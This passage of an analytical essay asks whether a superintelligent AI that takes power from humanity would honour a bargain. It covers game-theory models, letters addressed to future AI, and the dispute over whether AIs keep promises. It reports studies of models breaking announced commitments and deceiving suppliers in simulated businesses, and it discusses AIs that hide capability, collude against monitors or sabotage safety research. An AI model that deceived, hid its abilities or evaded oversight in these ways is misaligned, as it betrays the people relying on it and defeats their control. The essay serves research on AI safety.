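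People might also get their tenth by threatening to do damage. If *γ* is the part of its full output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed, it will leave people as well off as before only if:

share people need < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

At full independence the first term on the right is zero, so people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output. They might manage that early on. But suppose they could destroy 20 units of output when the AI was making 100. If its output then grew to 1,000 while their weapons stayed the same, they could destroy only 2%. To keep their tenth, they would need their destructive capacity to grow as fast as the AI's output.

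Such a threat works only while the loser can still carry it out, as Pinochet could while he commanded the army. An exile usually gives up his army when he leaves, and an AI bargaining over a handover would probably demand that humans give up any similar power.

### Better than fighting, worse than before

The table shows whether an acceptable deal exists, but not which deal people would get. That depends partly on the disagreement point, which for people may be much worse than life before AI.

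Suppose people had a well-being of 0.63 before the AI was built and would keep only half of it, about 0.32, if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them as little as it could. In the example, it needs to give them 5% of resources to keep them working, and at ten times the old productivity this gives them a well-being of about 0.39. They should accept, because this is more than the 0.32 they would otherwise have. Even though both sides act rationally and there is no violence, people end up 38% worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

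This can happen even if the AI depends on people completely. The outcome then depends on whether the AI is more patient than they are, acts faster, or can commit itself first. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. In about 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than before, even with an AI that didn't care about people at all, but the two sides reached such a division in only about 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not forecasts, but the gap between them comes from the AI's bargaining power.

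It also matters which people the AI needs. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of the population that controls the chips and their supply chain stays better off than before until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal about them by the time it is 50% independent.

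Competition between AIs helps less than one might hope. If several AIs bid for human help, they will bid up to what it is worth, which is 1 − *θ*. At 95% independence (*θ* = 0.95), that is 5%, no matter how many AIs bid.

If people have no leverage, an AI will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI a payoff in which a weight *α* goes to human well-being and the rest to its own goal. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, the weight must be more than:

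*κ* / (*κ* + *s*/*e*)

Here *κ* is the AI's capability, meaning its output from each unit of resources. With *s* at 10, an AI has to give human well-being more than 96% of the weight if its capability is 100, and more than 99.6% if its capability is 1,000. The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The rise towards 100% depends on the assumption that the AI's appetite for resources grows with its capability, faster than people learn to live on less. If the AI's goals can be satisfied, the required weight stops rising well short of 100%.

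Mohseni's test is also stricter than the one most exiles would apply, since a deposed ruler wants to stay alive and out of prison and does not expect to live as well as he did in the palace. People might likewise settle for much less than they have now, which would help a little. If they could survive on 1% of resources, the limit on the AI's independence would rise from 90% to 95%, where the 5% needed to sustain their labour becomes the obstacle. But at full independence, lowering the standard does not save the bargain, because an AI that neither feared people nor cared about them would lose by leaving them even a thousandth of resources.

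### Could the AI bind itself early?

People might refuse to let AI develop further if they expected worse terms later. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, people can stop the change to a more capable and independent AI and keep the terms they have, or let it go ahead and bargain again with the AI in a stronger position. In the model, they stop it whenever they expect the new terms to be worse.

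Stopping development can be bad for both sides, because a more capable AI could produce enough to make everyone better off. In one example, Mohseni compares an early AI with a capability of 2 to a later one with a capability of 100, and varies the later AI's independence and bargaining power. If the AI does not care about people, they stop development in 65% of cases even though some later division would have suited both sides better. If the AI gives human well-being 80% of the weight, the figure rises to 86%, because the AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose. At a weight of 99.8% or more, the problem disappears.

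It would also disappear if the AI could commit itself in the first period to what it would give people in the second. People would then stop development only when no later division could satisfy both sides. But the device that enforced the commitment would have to work on an AI that might be able to get around it. Mohseni does not describe such a device and argues only that people should build it while they can still stop development, because later the AI would have greater bargaining power and would use it to decide what the device enforced.

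People would also need to know how strong the AI had become. If they stop every AI they find to be highly capable, a capable AI does better to hide its ability, whether or not it is aligned. Tests would no longer reveal what people most needed to know, and an AI caught hiding its strength would not necessarily be hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against a rule that depends on capability alone.

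Even a sincere promise could fail if the victor were a population of AIs rather than a single AI. Suppose most of them leave people a tenth of their resources, and a few leave nothing. Those few keep more, so they grow faster. They die out only if their expected penalty is more than a tenth of their resources. If monitors catch half of them, the fine has to be more than 20% of their resources.

If the monitors are AIs from the same population, their monitoring gets worse as cheats spread among them. Suppose at first they catch half of the cheats and take half of what those cheats have. The honest AIs then win as long as cheats make up less than 60% of the population. Above that, the cheats take over, even if nobody decides to break the bargain with humanity.

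### Objections to Mohseni's model

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, descend from bacteria that moved into larger cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni argues that this partnership has lasted because the larger cells still need them. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, acquired another way to do an essential job that its mitochondria had done, and later lost them. Domesticated animals last for a different reason: people control how they breed. People could survive in the same way under AI, but few of those who hope for a partnership want that.

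A second objection is that economic growth will let an AI support people with a small share of its resources. Mohseni answers, much as Yudkowsky answers the argument from sunlight, that an indifferent AI has no reason to spend resources on people just because they need so little.

A third is that an AI with no need of people could simply leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they are no worse off when bargaining fails. But the AI could harm them without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. They are safe from this only if the AI does not want those things, and an AI with unlimited goals would want them.

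The last objection is that laws could protect people after they lose their leverage, much as they protect pensioners who no longer work. Mohseni asks who would enforce those laws. If another AI enforces them, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If the victorious AI obeys because of something in its own design, its makers have solved part of the alignment problem. Pensioners are in a stronger position because they can vote and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves.

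The main assumptions are hard to test. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will need and fear people less, and he says he has not proved it. New kinds of work that only people could do might keep appearing. That seems unlikely to last once robots can build and repair the machines that AIs run on, but it could last long enough to matter.

### Would anyone else be watching?

An AI with nothing to fear from people might still worry about what others would conclude from how it treated humanity. Turchin (2021) makes this case to the AI itself in *Message to Any Future AI*. He hopes that an AI that has escaped human control will read his text early on and decide that sparing people is in its own interest. Chakrabarti (2025) revises a similar letter, published by four other writers in 2023, in *Epistle to the Successor*.

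One argument that a victorious AI might gain by keeping the bargain is that it can't rule out others finding out how it treated humans. It might one day meet an alien civilisation that asks what happened to its makers. A second AI, loyal to humans, might be hiding somewhere on Earth. The victorious AI might even be in a simulation its designers built to see how it would behave.

Turchin puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 50% or more. He adds a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing the AI's behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is mainly about how it treats its creators. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5% risk that the AI would be switched off for treating people badly. He thinks treating them well would take less than a millionth of its resources, so the risk should outweigh this about 5,000 times over. The three percentages are guesses, but his argument would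 still hold if the risk were far smaller.

Turchin knows that this resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice. A standard objection is that an equally small chance could favour the opposite choice. For example, an alien civilisation might punish an AI for sparing a dangerous species. Turchin answers that the two choices are not symmetrical, because an AI can later kill people it has spared but cannot undo killing them.

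That is a good reason to wait, but not necessarily to keep a bargain. An AI could keep its options open by storing human genomes and brain scans. Turchin himself asks the AI, if it must kill people, to do it reversibly. Waiting is also risky if people might use the time to build a rival.

Donald Hobson, who commented on an early version of the message, objected that an AI that cares only about the real world should act as if it were not in a simulation, since nothing it does in a simulation affects that world. Turchin replies that aliens or other AIs could be watching in the real world too, and that designers might release only the AIs that had behaved well in tests. The second reply works only before release. An AI that has taken over the world has either passed its tests or is still in one, and by Hobson's argument, it should ignore the possibility that it is still being tested.

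If an AI changed its behaviour because of a 0.5% chance that somebody's story was true, anybody with a story could control it. Turchin tries to prevent this by declaring that he is the only genuine messenger and that all later prophets are false. A sensible AI would more likely learn to ignore all such messages, including his. He estimates the chance that his message would make a dangerous AI safer at about 1%.

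Real aliens would be a better audience than imaginary simulators, but it is not obvious what they would learn. A powerful civilisation might see that the AI had cheated a party too weak to punish it, and conclude that the AI would still deal honestly with the strong. Weaker civilisations would have more reason to worry, so if the AI hoped they would surrender without a fight, it would want them to know that it had kept its terms with humanity. They would be in the same position as the next ruler in the exile case.

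Aliens would have to find out whether the AI had kept the bargain, however. Chakrabarti suggests that they may have picked up radio signals from Earth and could tell if the AI had destroyed humanity and later recreated it. Broadcasts from the 1930s have now travelled about 90 light-years, reaching roughly ten thousand of our galaxy's more than one hundred billion stars. Nobody beyond that distance could have heard of us yet, and the AI could control much of what they heard later. It could also satisfy most observers by keeping a few thousand healthy people in a space station. The AI might think a good reputation justified keeping the station, but not sparing eight billion people and a planet.

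Chakrabarti argues that by sparing humanity, an AI would help establish a norm against destroying one's creators, which might later protect it from its own successors. An AI that spread to other stars could not supervise its distant copies, because a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive. Some of those copies might change their goals and become stronger than the original. The comparison with a deposed ruler holds here, since the AI would one day be in humanity's position. But the norm would protect the AI only if its successors cared about the precedent. Chakrabarti concedes that human ideas about norms come from short-lived creatures who live close together, and will probably not apply to an AI without large changes. An AI could also avoid the danger by building only successors whose goals it could check.

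Other AIs on Earth might matter sooner. Suppose the victor won with the help of a hundred weaker AIs and promised each of them a share. If it took back humanity's share, the helpers would all have reason to doubt their own. If humanity's share were 1% of everything, the helpers produced 30%, and one in ten of them stopped cooperating, the victor would lose 3% to gain 1%. It might reassure them by pointing out that they were still useful and people were not. If that failed, it would have a solid reason to keep the bargain until it no longer needed the helpers either.

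## Would an AI keep a promise for its own sake?

In March 1980 the deposed Shah of Iran was dying of cancer, and few governments would take him in. Anwar Sadat of Egypt took him in, although the Shah had little left to offer him and Iran's new rulers were furious. When the Shah died that July, Sadat gave him a state funeral. Sadat said he was repaying a friend who had helped Egypt.

People sometimes keep promises even when they gain nothing by it. Once a victorious AI no longer needed or feared people, a bargain with humanity would last only if the AI cared about people or about keeping its word.

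In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not care about keeping its word. They imagine a young AI that is indifferent to people, who could still shut it down. The AI promises that if people let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a significant part of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse.

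### Where human honour comes from

Anyone who deals with the same neighbours repeatedly benefits from a reputation for keeping promises. But that benefit comes late, while cheating often brings an immediate one. Genes that made people honest only when their reputation was at stake would have served them best, but natural selection is unlikely to produce such precise genes. A general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily, and it still affects people when nobody is watching and the other side has nothing more to give.

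An AI acquires its habits by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model little by little so that it does better in training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the human shortcut of valuing promises for their own sake. A capable AI could work out which promises were useful to keep, and feel nothing about breaking the rest. They compare honour to curiosity. A capable AI will investigate surprising things because it learns from them, but it won't necessarily enjoy murder mysteries as people do.

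Human honour would be a weak guarantee even if an AI had it. The anthropologist Donald Brown's list of things found in nearly all cultures includes promises, but not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers. New rulers have often betrayed the backers who brought them to power, and colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other rulers rewarded even their foreign supporters generously. They add that human cooperation depends on many other shared values. For example, a new government that thinks little of its promise to an exile may still be reluctant to kill an old man.

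Training might leave an AI with some wish to keep promises, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy that wish in a strange way. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because those foods helped their ancestors survive, and now they satisfy it with ice cream. An AI that liked keeping promises might, for example, make billions of trivial promises to copies of itself and keep every one.

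This is a good explanation of why a mind need not have honour, but the same reasoning gives some support to the view that an AI could have it. "Keep your promises" is a simpler rule than "keep your promises unless nobody can check", and training might produce the simpler rule first, as natural selection did. It is harder to say whether an AI would keep following the rule once it was clever enough to recognise every case in which it would gain by breaking a promise.

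### Can a young AI bind the mature one?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They call this trained manner a mask and think it may still control much of what a weaker AI does, but they expect it to fail when the AI becomes superintelligent. They would therefore treat the smarter version as a different person. In their view, the weaker AI can't bind it even with a sincere promise, much as most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at the age of four.

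Other comparisons are more hopeful. Governments usually repay debts that their opponents ran up, and companies honour contracts that long-dead directors signed. In these cases, the successor only has to accept that it has inherited a promise someone else made.

Successors do not always accept that a predecessor's promise binds them. The Gambian government disowns the promise to Yahya Jammeh by saying that somebody else made it, and a mature AI could disown its younger self's promise in the same way. The AI might even have better grounds than the Gambian government if its developers had trained it from scratch on different data.

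### Buying a used car from someone smarter than you

Even if an AI could bind its future self, it would still have to convince people that it had done so. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory that knows a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory and its AI both have strong reason to make a deal. But when the AI says it has committed itself, it could be telling the truth, lying, or wrong about what it will want later, and the people in the laboratory cannot tell which.

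They compare this to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and a salesman asks for $8,000. You should buy only if the chance that the car works is more than 80%. If half the cars on the market work, a car picked at random is worth $5,000 to you on average, so you should refuse, and an honest salesman loses the sale because of the dishonest ones.

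Buying a car is riskier when the salesmen are smarter than you and can see how little you know about cars, because they may sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to you. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the most realistic comparison, because an AI might keep its deals with anyone able to detect a false promise and cheat everyone else.

A desperate buyer might take the risk anyway. Someone stranded in a desert should pay $8,000 for even a one-in-ten chance of a working car, and people facing a war they would almost certainly lose would be in a similar position. But the chance is one in ten only if the salesman picks a car at random. If he sells a broken one to every customer who can't check, the chance is close to zero, no matter how badly they need it to work.

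The AI could offer people tools for checking its sincerity or help them build safeguards, but people would then have to decide whether to trust that help. An AI that was not very intelligent might be wrong about its own future behaviour, and a very intelligent one could build safeguards it knew how to get around.

### Programs that can read each other

Two AIs might not have this problem. To explain why, Yudkowsky and Soares use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or inform on the other. Each serves two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Each suspect serves a year less by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years instead of two.

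In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an analysis of computer programs that play this game after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent, and otherwise informs. A program that always informs can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot will never prove that such a program stays silent.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. But a result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out of this:

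1. Let *P* be the statement that both programs stay silent.
2. If *P* had a proof, each program would find it and stay silent, so *P* would be true.
3. The system of logic that the programs use can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself.
5. *P* therefore has a proof. Both programs find it, and both stay silent.

This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. Neither needs a sense of honour, because each can check whether the other will stay silent and would inform on it if not.

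A deal between people and an AI could work in the same way, but only if people could predict what the AI would do as a superintelligence and would refuse to release one that was going to cheat. Otherwise the superintelligence could conclude that they would have released it whatever it intended, so it had no reason to repay them. The institute also designed a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everybody. People who released any AI that made a convincing promise would be in the same position as those programs.

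Yudkowsky and Soares use logical proof only as a simple model of reliable reasoning, and real AIs are not expected to run on it. A very good prediction might be enough without a proof. But people would have to predict the choices of a mind that did not exist yet and would be much more capable than the one they could examine. The AI might predict people quite well, but that would help only the AI.

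### What an AI could learn from human writing

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that today's models did not have to evolve a sense of honour, because they learned from people who had one. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of contracts, oaths and anger at people who break their word. It can learn the human idea of a promise from that writing.

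Developers then train their models to be honest. Anthropic trains Claude with a long document called a constitution. It published the current version in January 2026, and said in the announcement that it wanted Claude to hold high standards of honesty. Fortune explains that Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so the method doesn't rely only on human feedback. *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text it has learned from.

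Gradient descent would be unlikely to hit on human honour by accident, but developers are deliberately training models to imitate people who have it, which weakens the argument from evolution. This reply is strongest for models like today's, and Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that such models may keep some deals. It is harder to say whether the habit of keeping them would carry over to a superintelligence.

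An AI also learns from human writing the many ways people get out of their promises, such as finding exceptions or saying that circumstances have changed. It could still believe it was honest while concluding that an old agreement with humanity did not cover the present case.

Later models may also learn less by imitating people and more by practising tasks, with rewards for good results. If a model sometimes gets a better result by breaking a promise, and nobody notices, training will reward the breach. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

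Honesty would also have to survive many generations of AI, which may increasingly train one another. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing it on intact, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. The true chance could be higher, because an honest AI might take great care to make its successor honest, or lower, because the last few generations might differ from their predecessors far more than the early ones did.

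More capable models might also become better at keeping promises, because they would better understand what people expect of them. Experiments on existing models give some support to both possibilities.

### How often do models break their word?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six simple games with three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then let it choose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 64% for GPT-5, 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% for Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models.

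In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill evenly. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives its diner $5 worth of pleasure, and an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If all five announce that they will order the cheap dish and then do so, each comes out $3 ahead. If one switches to the expensive dish, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others $1.80 each. If everyone switches, each comes out $2 ahead.

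Other departures from an announced plan would harm nobody. Suppose five players are deciding whether to go to a bar that is fun only when fewer than half of them go. If three announce that they are going but one of them stays at home, all three are better off. Models departed from their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

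Another model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the explanations the models gave for more than 20,000 broken promises and judged that most showed little or no awareness of going back on an announcement. Shi and colleagues think the models were mostly just picking the action with the best payoff.

The 56.6% figure is poor evidence of how often models would break a promise of their own. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were going back on statements they hadn't chosen. Each game lasted one round, so no model could lose its reputation by doing this. The instructions also told the models to maximise their payout, which made a false announcement more like a bluff in poker than a broken promise. All nine models are now well behind the best available.

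A later experiment by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed two of these limits by having models write their own announcements and play ten rounds with groups of five. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (joint project) | 96.7% (restaurant bill) |
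| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (joint project) | 61.9% (finding a volunteer) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishing lake) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

The models also wrote private plans before each announcement. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in these plans. Many of these models therefore planned the breach before making the announcement, although a written plan may not show everything that influenced a model's choice.

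The models often became more honest when a game was repeated. In the restaurant game, groups of Claude models broke all their announcements in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. But a handover would happen only once, so the first round is probably the better guide.

Honesty didn't always make the models more generous either. When Claude and GPT models played the restaurant game together, at first they announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although everyone still got the poor $2 result. An AI that was honest in this way would still not spare people, though it would warn them first.

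A single Llama model fared much worse among four Claude models. It seemed to treat their announcements as commitments, and ordered the cheap dish when they said they would. The Claude models then ordered the expensive one. The Llama model earned an average of 2 cents a round, while they earned $2.62. People would be making the same mistake if they believed an AI's promise because they would have meant it themselves.

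Other experiments have found fewer broken promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), six models could contribute tokens to a common fund. A Qwen model broke about 19 of its 143 explicit promises (13.3%), and every other model's rate was roughly a tenth of that or less. Grok contributed very little but hardly ever deceived anyone about it. These promises came from the models themselves, which may partly explain why they kept so many more of them.

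### Have newer models improved?

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine and tells it to make as much money as it can in a year. The models' behaviour has not improved steadily with each release. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but that Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and more like the earlier models. The company thinks models learn bad behaviour when training rewards it, but avoid thinking of themselves as bad and so find ways to justify what they do.

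TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in a competition with other models, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. The truces seem to have been price agreements, which are often illegal between real companies. A judge might therefore not blame Opus 5 for breaking them, but it had still agreed to them.

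Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that the next group of models did not fix prices together, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid that it had received some shipments twice. These suppliers are a better comparison with humanity after a handover than the players in a game, because the suppliers had already done their part.

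All these models had been told to make money, and a model with kinder instructions might well have paid its bills. But a misaligned AI would also have a goal, and these tests suggest that training in honesty doesn't reliably hold when cheating would help a model reach its goal.

### Promises that a model cannot keep

A model can also fail to keep its word without meaning to cheat. If a chatbot promises to remind you of something tomorrow but runs only when you write to it, no reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar favours. Four small open models, given no tools and no information about their limits, made a promise they could not keep or falsely reported that the job was done in 45.9% of their replies. People who checked a sample of the replies were less strict than the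 automatic checker, but their judgments would still put the rate at 31.5% or more.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed only 4.4% of the time, though it also judged its own replies. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted. Telling the models plainly what they could and could not do reduced the failure rate to 25% for the small models and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. More capable models seem to understand better which promises they can keep.

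Tang and colleagues describe a type of failure that is very close to the young AI's problem. A chatbot may promise that a colleague will call you back when it has no way to make anyone call. An AI that promises what its successor will do has the same difficulty. A model that was good at avoiding empty promises might honestly refuse to make this one, which would leave people without a deal.

Models are less reliable at recognising who can cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) placed six models in a simulated office where each promised to do something for one person, such as book a room. Normally only that person, or someone she has chosen, can cancel the promise. But when a colleague with no such right told GPT-6.1 Sol not to bother, it dropped the promise 83% of the time, usually without checking with the person it had promised. Some smaller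 models made the opposite mistake and carried out promises after the right person had cancelled them.

GPT-6.1 Sol dropped promises when someone with no right to cancel them said it could, but it almost stopped doing so when given a paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise. This is encouraging because it suggests that the mistake came from confusion about which rule to apply, and that the model would follow the right one when told. But a promise to humanity would be owed to billions of people, and no one person could clearly release the AI from it. An AI that made this mistake after a handover might drop the whole bargain because one president or company director said it could.

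### Deals that depend on humans keeping their word

Some researchers are already working on deals with AIs, but they mostly want to solve the opposite problem of how people could make promises an AI would believe.

*Making deals with early schemers*, by the non-profit Redwood Research, describes an AI in 2028 that is secretly misaligned but has little chance of taking over. The AI quietly sabotages safety research, and its more dangerous successor later seizes power. Redwood thinks people might prevent this by paying the first AI to help them. They could give money to a foundation that would look after the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop its sabotage, reveal security holes and show researchers how it had been deceiving them.

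The AI would have good reason to doubt the offer. Researchers often lie to models to see how they will behave, and an AI that admits to sabotage gives up its secret before it gets anything in return. Redwood therefore treats human credibility as the main obstacle.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes a way to reduce that obstacle. An AI company would choose a pair of markers and promise not to lie to its models in any statement between them, with a few published exceptions. It would stop users from typing the markers, record every use, and appoint someone to check the records every quarter. It would also avoid making false offers of cooperation to models that didn't know about the policy. If a model were harmed by helping the company, the company would intend to compensate it, and would store the model so that it could do so later.

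People have already kept one small promise to an AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted such offers more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare.

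Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to be honest with AIs, although they expect nothing in return from a superintelligence. They think it was wrong of some users in 2024 to promise ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying.

In a handover, though, people would give up their power first, and the AI would then have to keep its word. Redwood discusses this side of a deal only briefly. It hopes that an early AI would keep a deal because people could check much of its work straight away and investigate the rest later with better tools. The AI's reward would also depend on humans remaining in control. After a handover, nobody could investigate the AI without its permission, and it would no longer need a reward from anyone.

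It is also unclear whom a deal would bind. Transformer points out that an agreement with one conversation, or one personality that a model adopts, might mean nothing to the others. Redwood suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that it remembers the deal across all of them. That might work for a single model, but a company would have to repeat the training for each successor, and after a handover it would no longer control the successors.

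People could try to judge an AI by its record, as they do with one another. Suppose an AI seems equally likely to be sincere or waiting for a chance to cheat. If a waiting AI would keep every promise until its chance came, even a thousand kept promises would leave the chance that the AI is sincere at 50%. If a waiting AI would slip up on 1% of its promises, an unbroken record of 300 kept promises would raise that chance to about 95%. But if it would slip up on only 0.1%, the same record would raise the chance to just 57%. A good record is weaker evidence of sincerity as AIs become more capable, because a more capable AI would make fewer mistakes while waiting to cheat.

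Redwood's deals could still help with this indirectly. If researchers paid an early AI to reveal that it had been making false promises, they would have a real example of a dishonest AI to study. They could compare its inner workings when it lied and when it told the truth, and test whether their methods could detect the difference. They would need many such examples before they could trust those methods on a superintelligence, and they would have to collect them while people could still refuse to hand over power.

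## Could a protected reserve for humans take the place of exile?

A human reserve is a territory, or a share of resources, that AI systems would leave to humans after a handover. The idea appeals to people who doubt that humanity could flee from a superintelligence or hold it to a bargain. People in a reserve would not need to flee, and the AI might not have to promise anything, as long as it preferred to leave them there.

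Napoleon's two exiles came close to being reserves. In April 1814 the powers that had beaten him gave him Elba, a small island off Italy, to rule for life, and promised him 2 million francs a year, which the new French king never paid. Short of money and worried that his enemies would move him somewhere more remote, Napoleon sailed back to France after less than ten months with about 1,000 men and took power again. After his defeat at Waterloo, Britain sent him to St Helena, in the South Atlantic, with more than 2,000 soldiers to guard him, and he died there in 1821.

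Russia protects Bashar al-Assad from Syria, but Napoleon had no such protector on Elba or St Helena. On Elba, his enemies decided whether he got his money. On St Helena, they decided whom he could see and how far he could ride without an escort. People in a human reserve would be in Napoleon's position, because the AI would be their landlord, guard and judge, and they could appeal to nobody else.

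### From one island to the Solar System

The smallest reserve proposed is Iceland, in an online satire where humanity gives AI the rest of the universe. To strengthen its bargaining position, humanity would put nuclear weapons on dead man's switches and build a device to destroy the Earth's magnetic field, so that cosmic rays would corrupt computer memory. Eight billion people in Iceland would live at nearly 80,000 per square kilometre, almost three times the density of Manhattan. One reader objected that the AI would probably want Iceland for itself, because computers are easy to cool there. The objection is sound, because a reserve is safest on land that nobody stronger wants.

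In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible futures without choosing between them. In one, superintelligent AIs own vast machine zones, people and machines mix in other zones, and some people live in human-only zones. The only law is that everyone respects everyone else's property. The human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on never to sell land to non-humans. These zones also ban enhanced humans and any machine as intelligent as a person. Life there is much like life today, with less poverty and disease.

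Tegmark doubts that the zones would last. The AIs would need nothing from people, so they might stop respecting human property. Even if they respected it, they could buy the land after persuading residents to campaign for land sales. Someone who hated machines might still sell a field to save a sick child. The population could also dwindle without any pressure from the AIs. If women had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be about 0.7 times the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would die out in about 2,000 years.

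In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to keep the whole Earth for people. He expected robot companies to do nearly all the work by about 2050. Governments would tax the companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. Robots would never get the vote. People would build human rights and competition law into each company's goals, along with "police" clauses that made law-abiding companies act together against any rogue. The same clauses could make them defend the planet against machines from space.

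Moravec's plan reverses a deposed ruler's exile, because the stronger party would leave and the weaker would keep the Earth. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human, for example by moving their mind into a machine, would have to leave the Earth and give up their vote, pension and police protection. In return they would get complete freedom and enough money for a comfortable home in space.

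The plan depends on the laws built into the machines, and Moravec described how those laws might fail. He expected companies to move their most dangerous research into space. If the parent company on Earth went bankrupt, its machines in space would keep running without an owner and redesign themselves without any human voters to check the changes. He expected the old laws to matter less and less to them, although he thought immortal machines would value a reputation for decency.

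Two years later, Moravec was more pessimistic about the reserve, though still cheerful about robots. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt reports that Moravec expected the machines in space to want the Earth eventually. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said. When Platt suggested that the system of built-in laws looked unstable, Moravec agreed.

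*Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, proposes reserving the Earth or the whole Solar System for humans forever. People who had already made AI safe would make this promise when they had to decide what to do with the universe. It might be better to fill the universe with digital minds, or with something stranger, but people can't think clearly about that while their own survival depends on the answer. A guaranteed sanctuary would remove the threat, much as a safe exit lets a ruler consider resigning without fear of execution.

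The essay estimates that a reserve would mean giving up one star system out of perhaps a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). That total is probably a few thousand times too high, because only about four billion galaxies are within reach, but the share is tiny either way. The reserve seems the most sensible of the proposals. But only people who still control AI can promise it, so the promise would have to come before a handover, and whoever held power afterwards would have to honour it.

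*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* describes a reserve for humans that would not depend on anyone's promise. The essay argues that the economies of humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI) would drift apart until they barely interacted, and that to future humans it might seem as if superintelligence "never happened". The AI would get its materials and energy elsewhere, monitor people using few resources, and enforce the boundary.

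An AI can mine asteroids without giving up the Earth, even though asteroids suit machines in some ways, with no rain or mud and hardly any gravity. The AI would also have to stop people from building a second superintelligence. One critic pointed out that people would then have gained nothing by building the first, and would have done better not to start. A defender of the theory replied that it describes the eventual outcome and not how to get there, and accepted that the transition would be extremely dangerous.

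### Zoos, archives and copies

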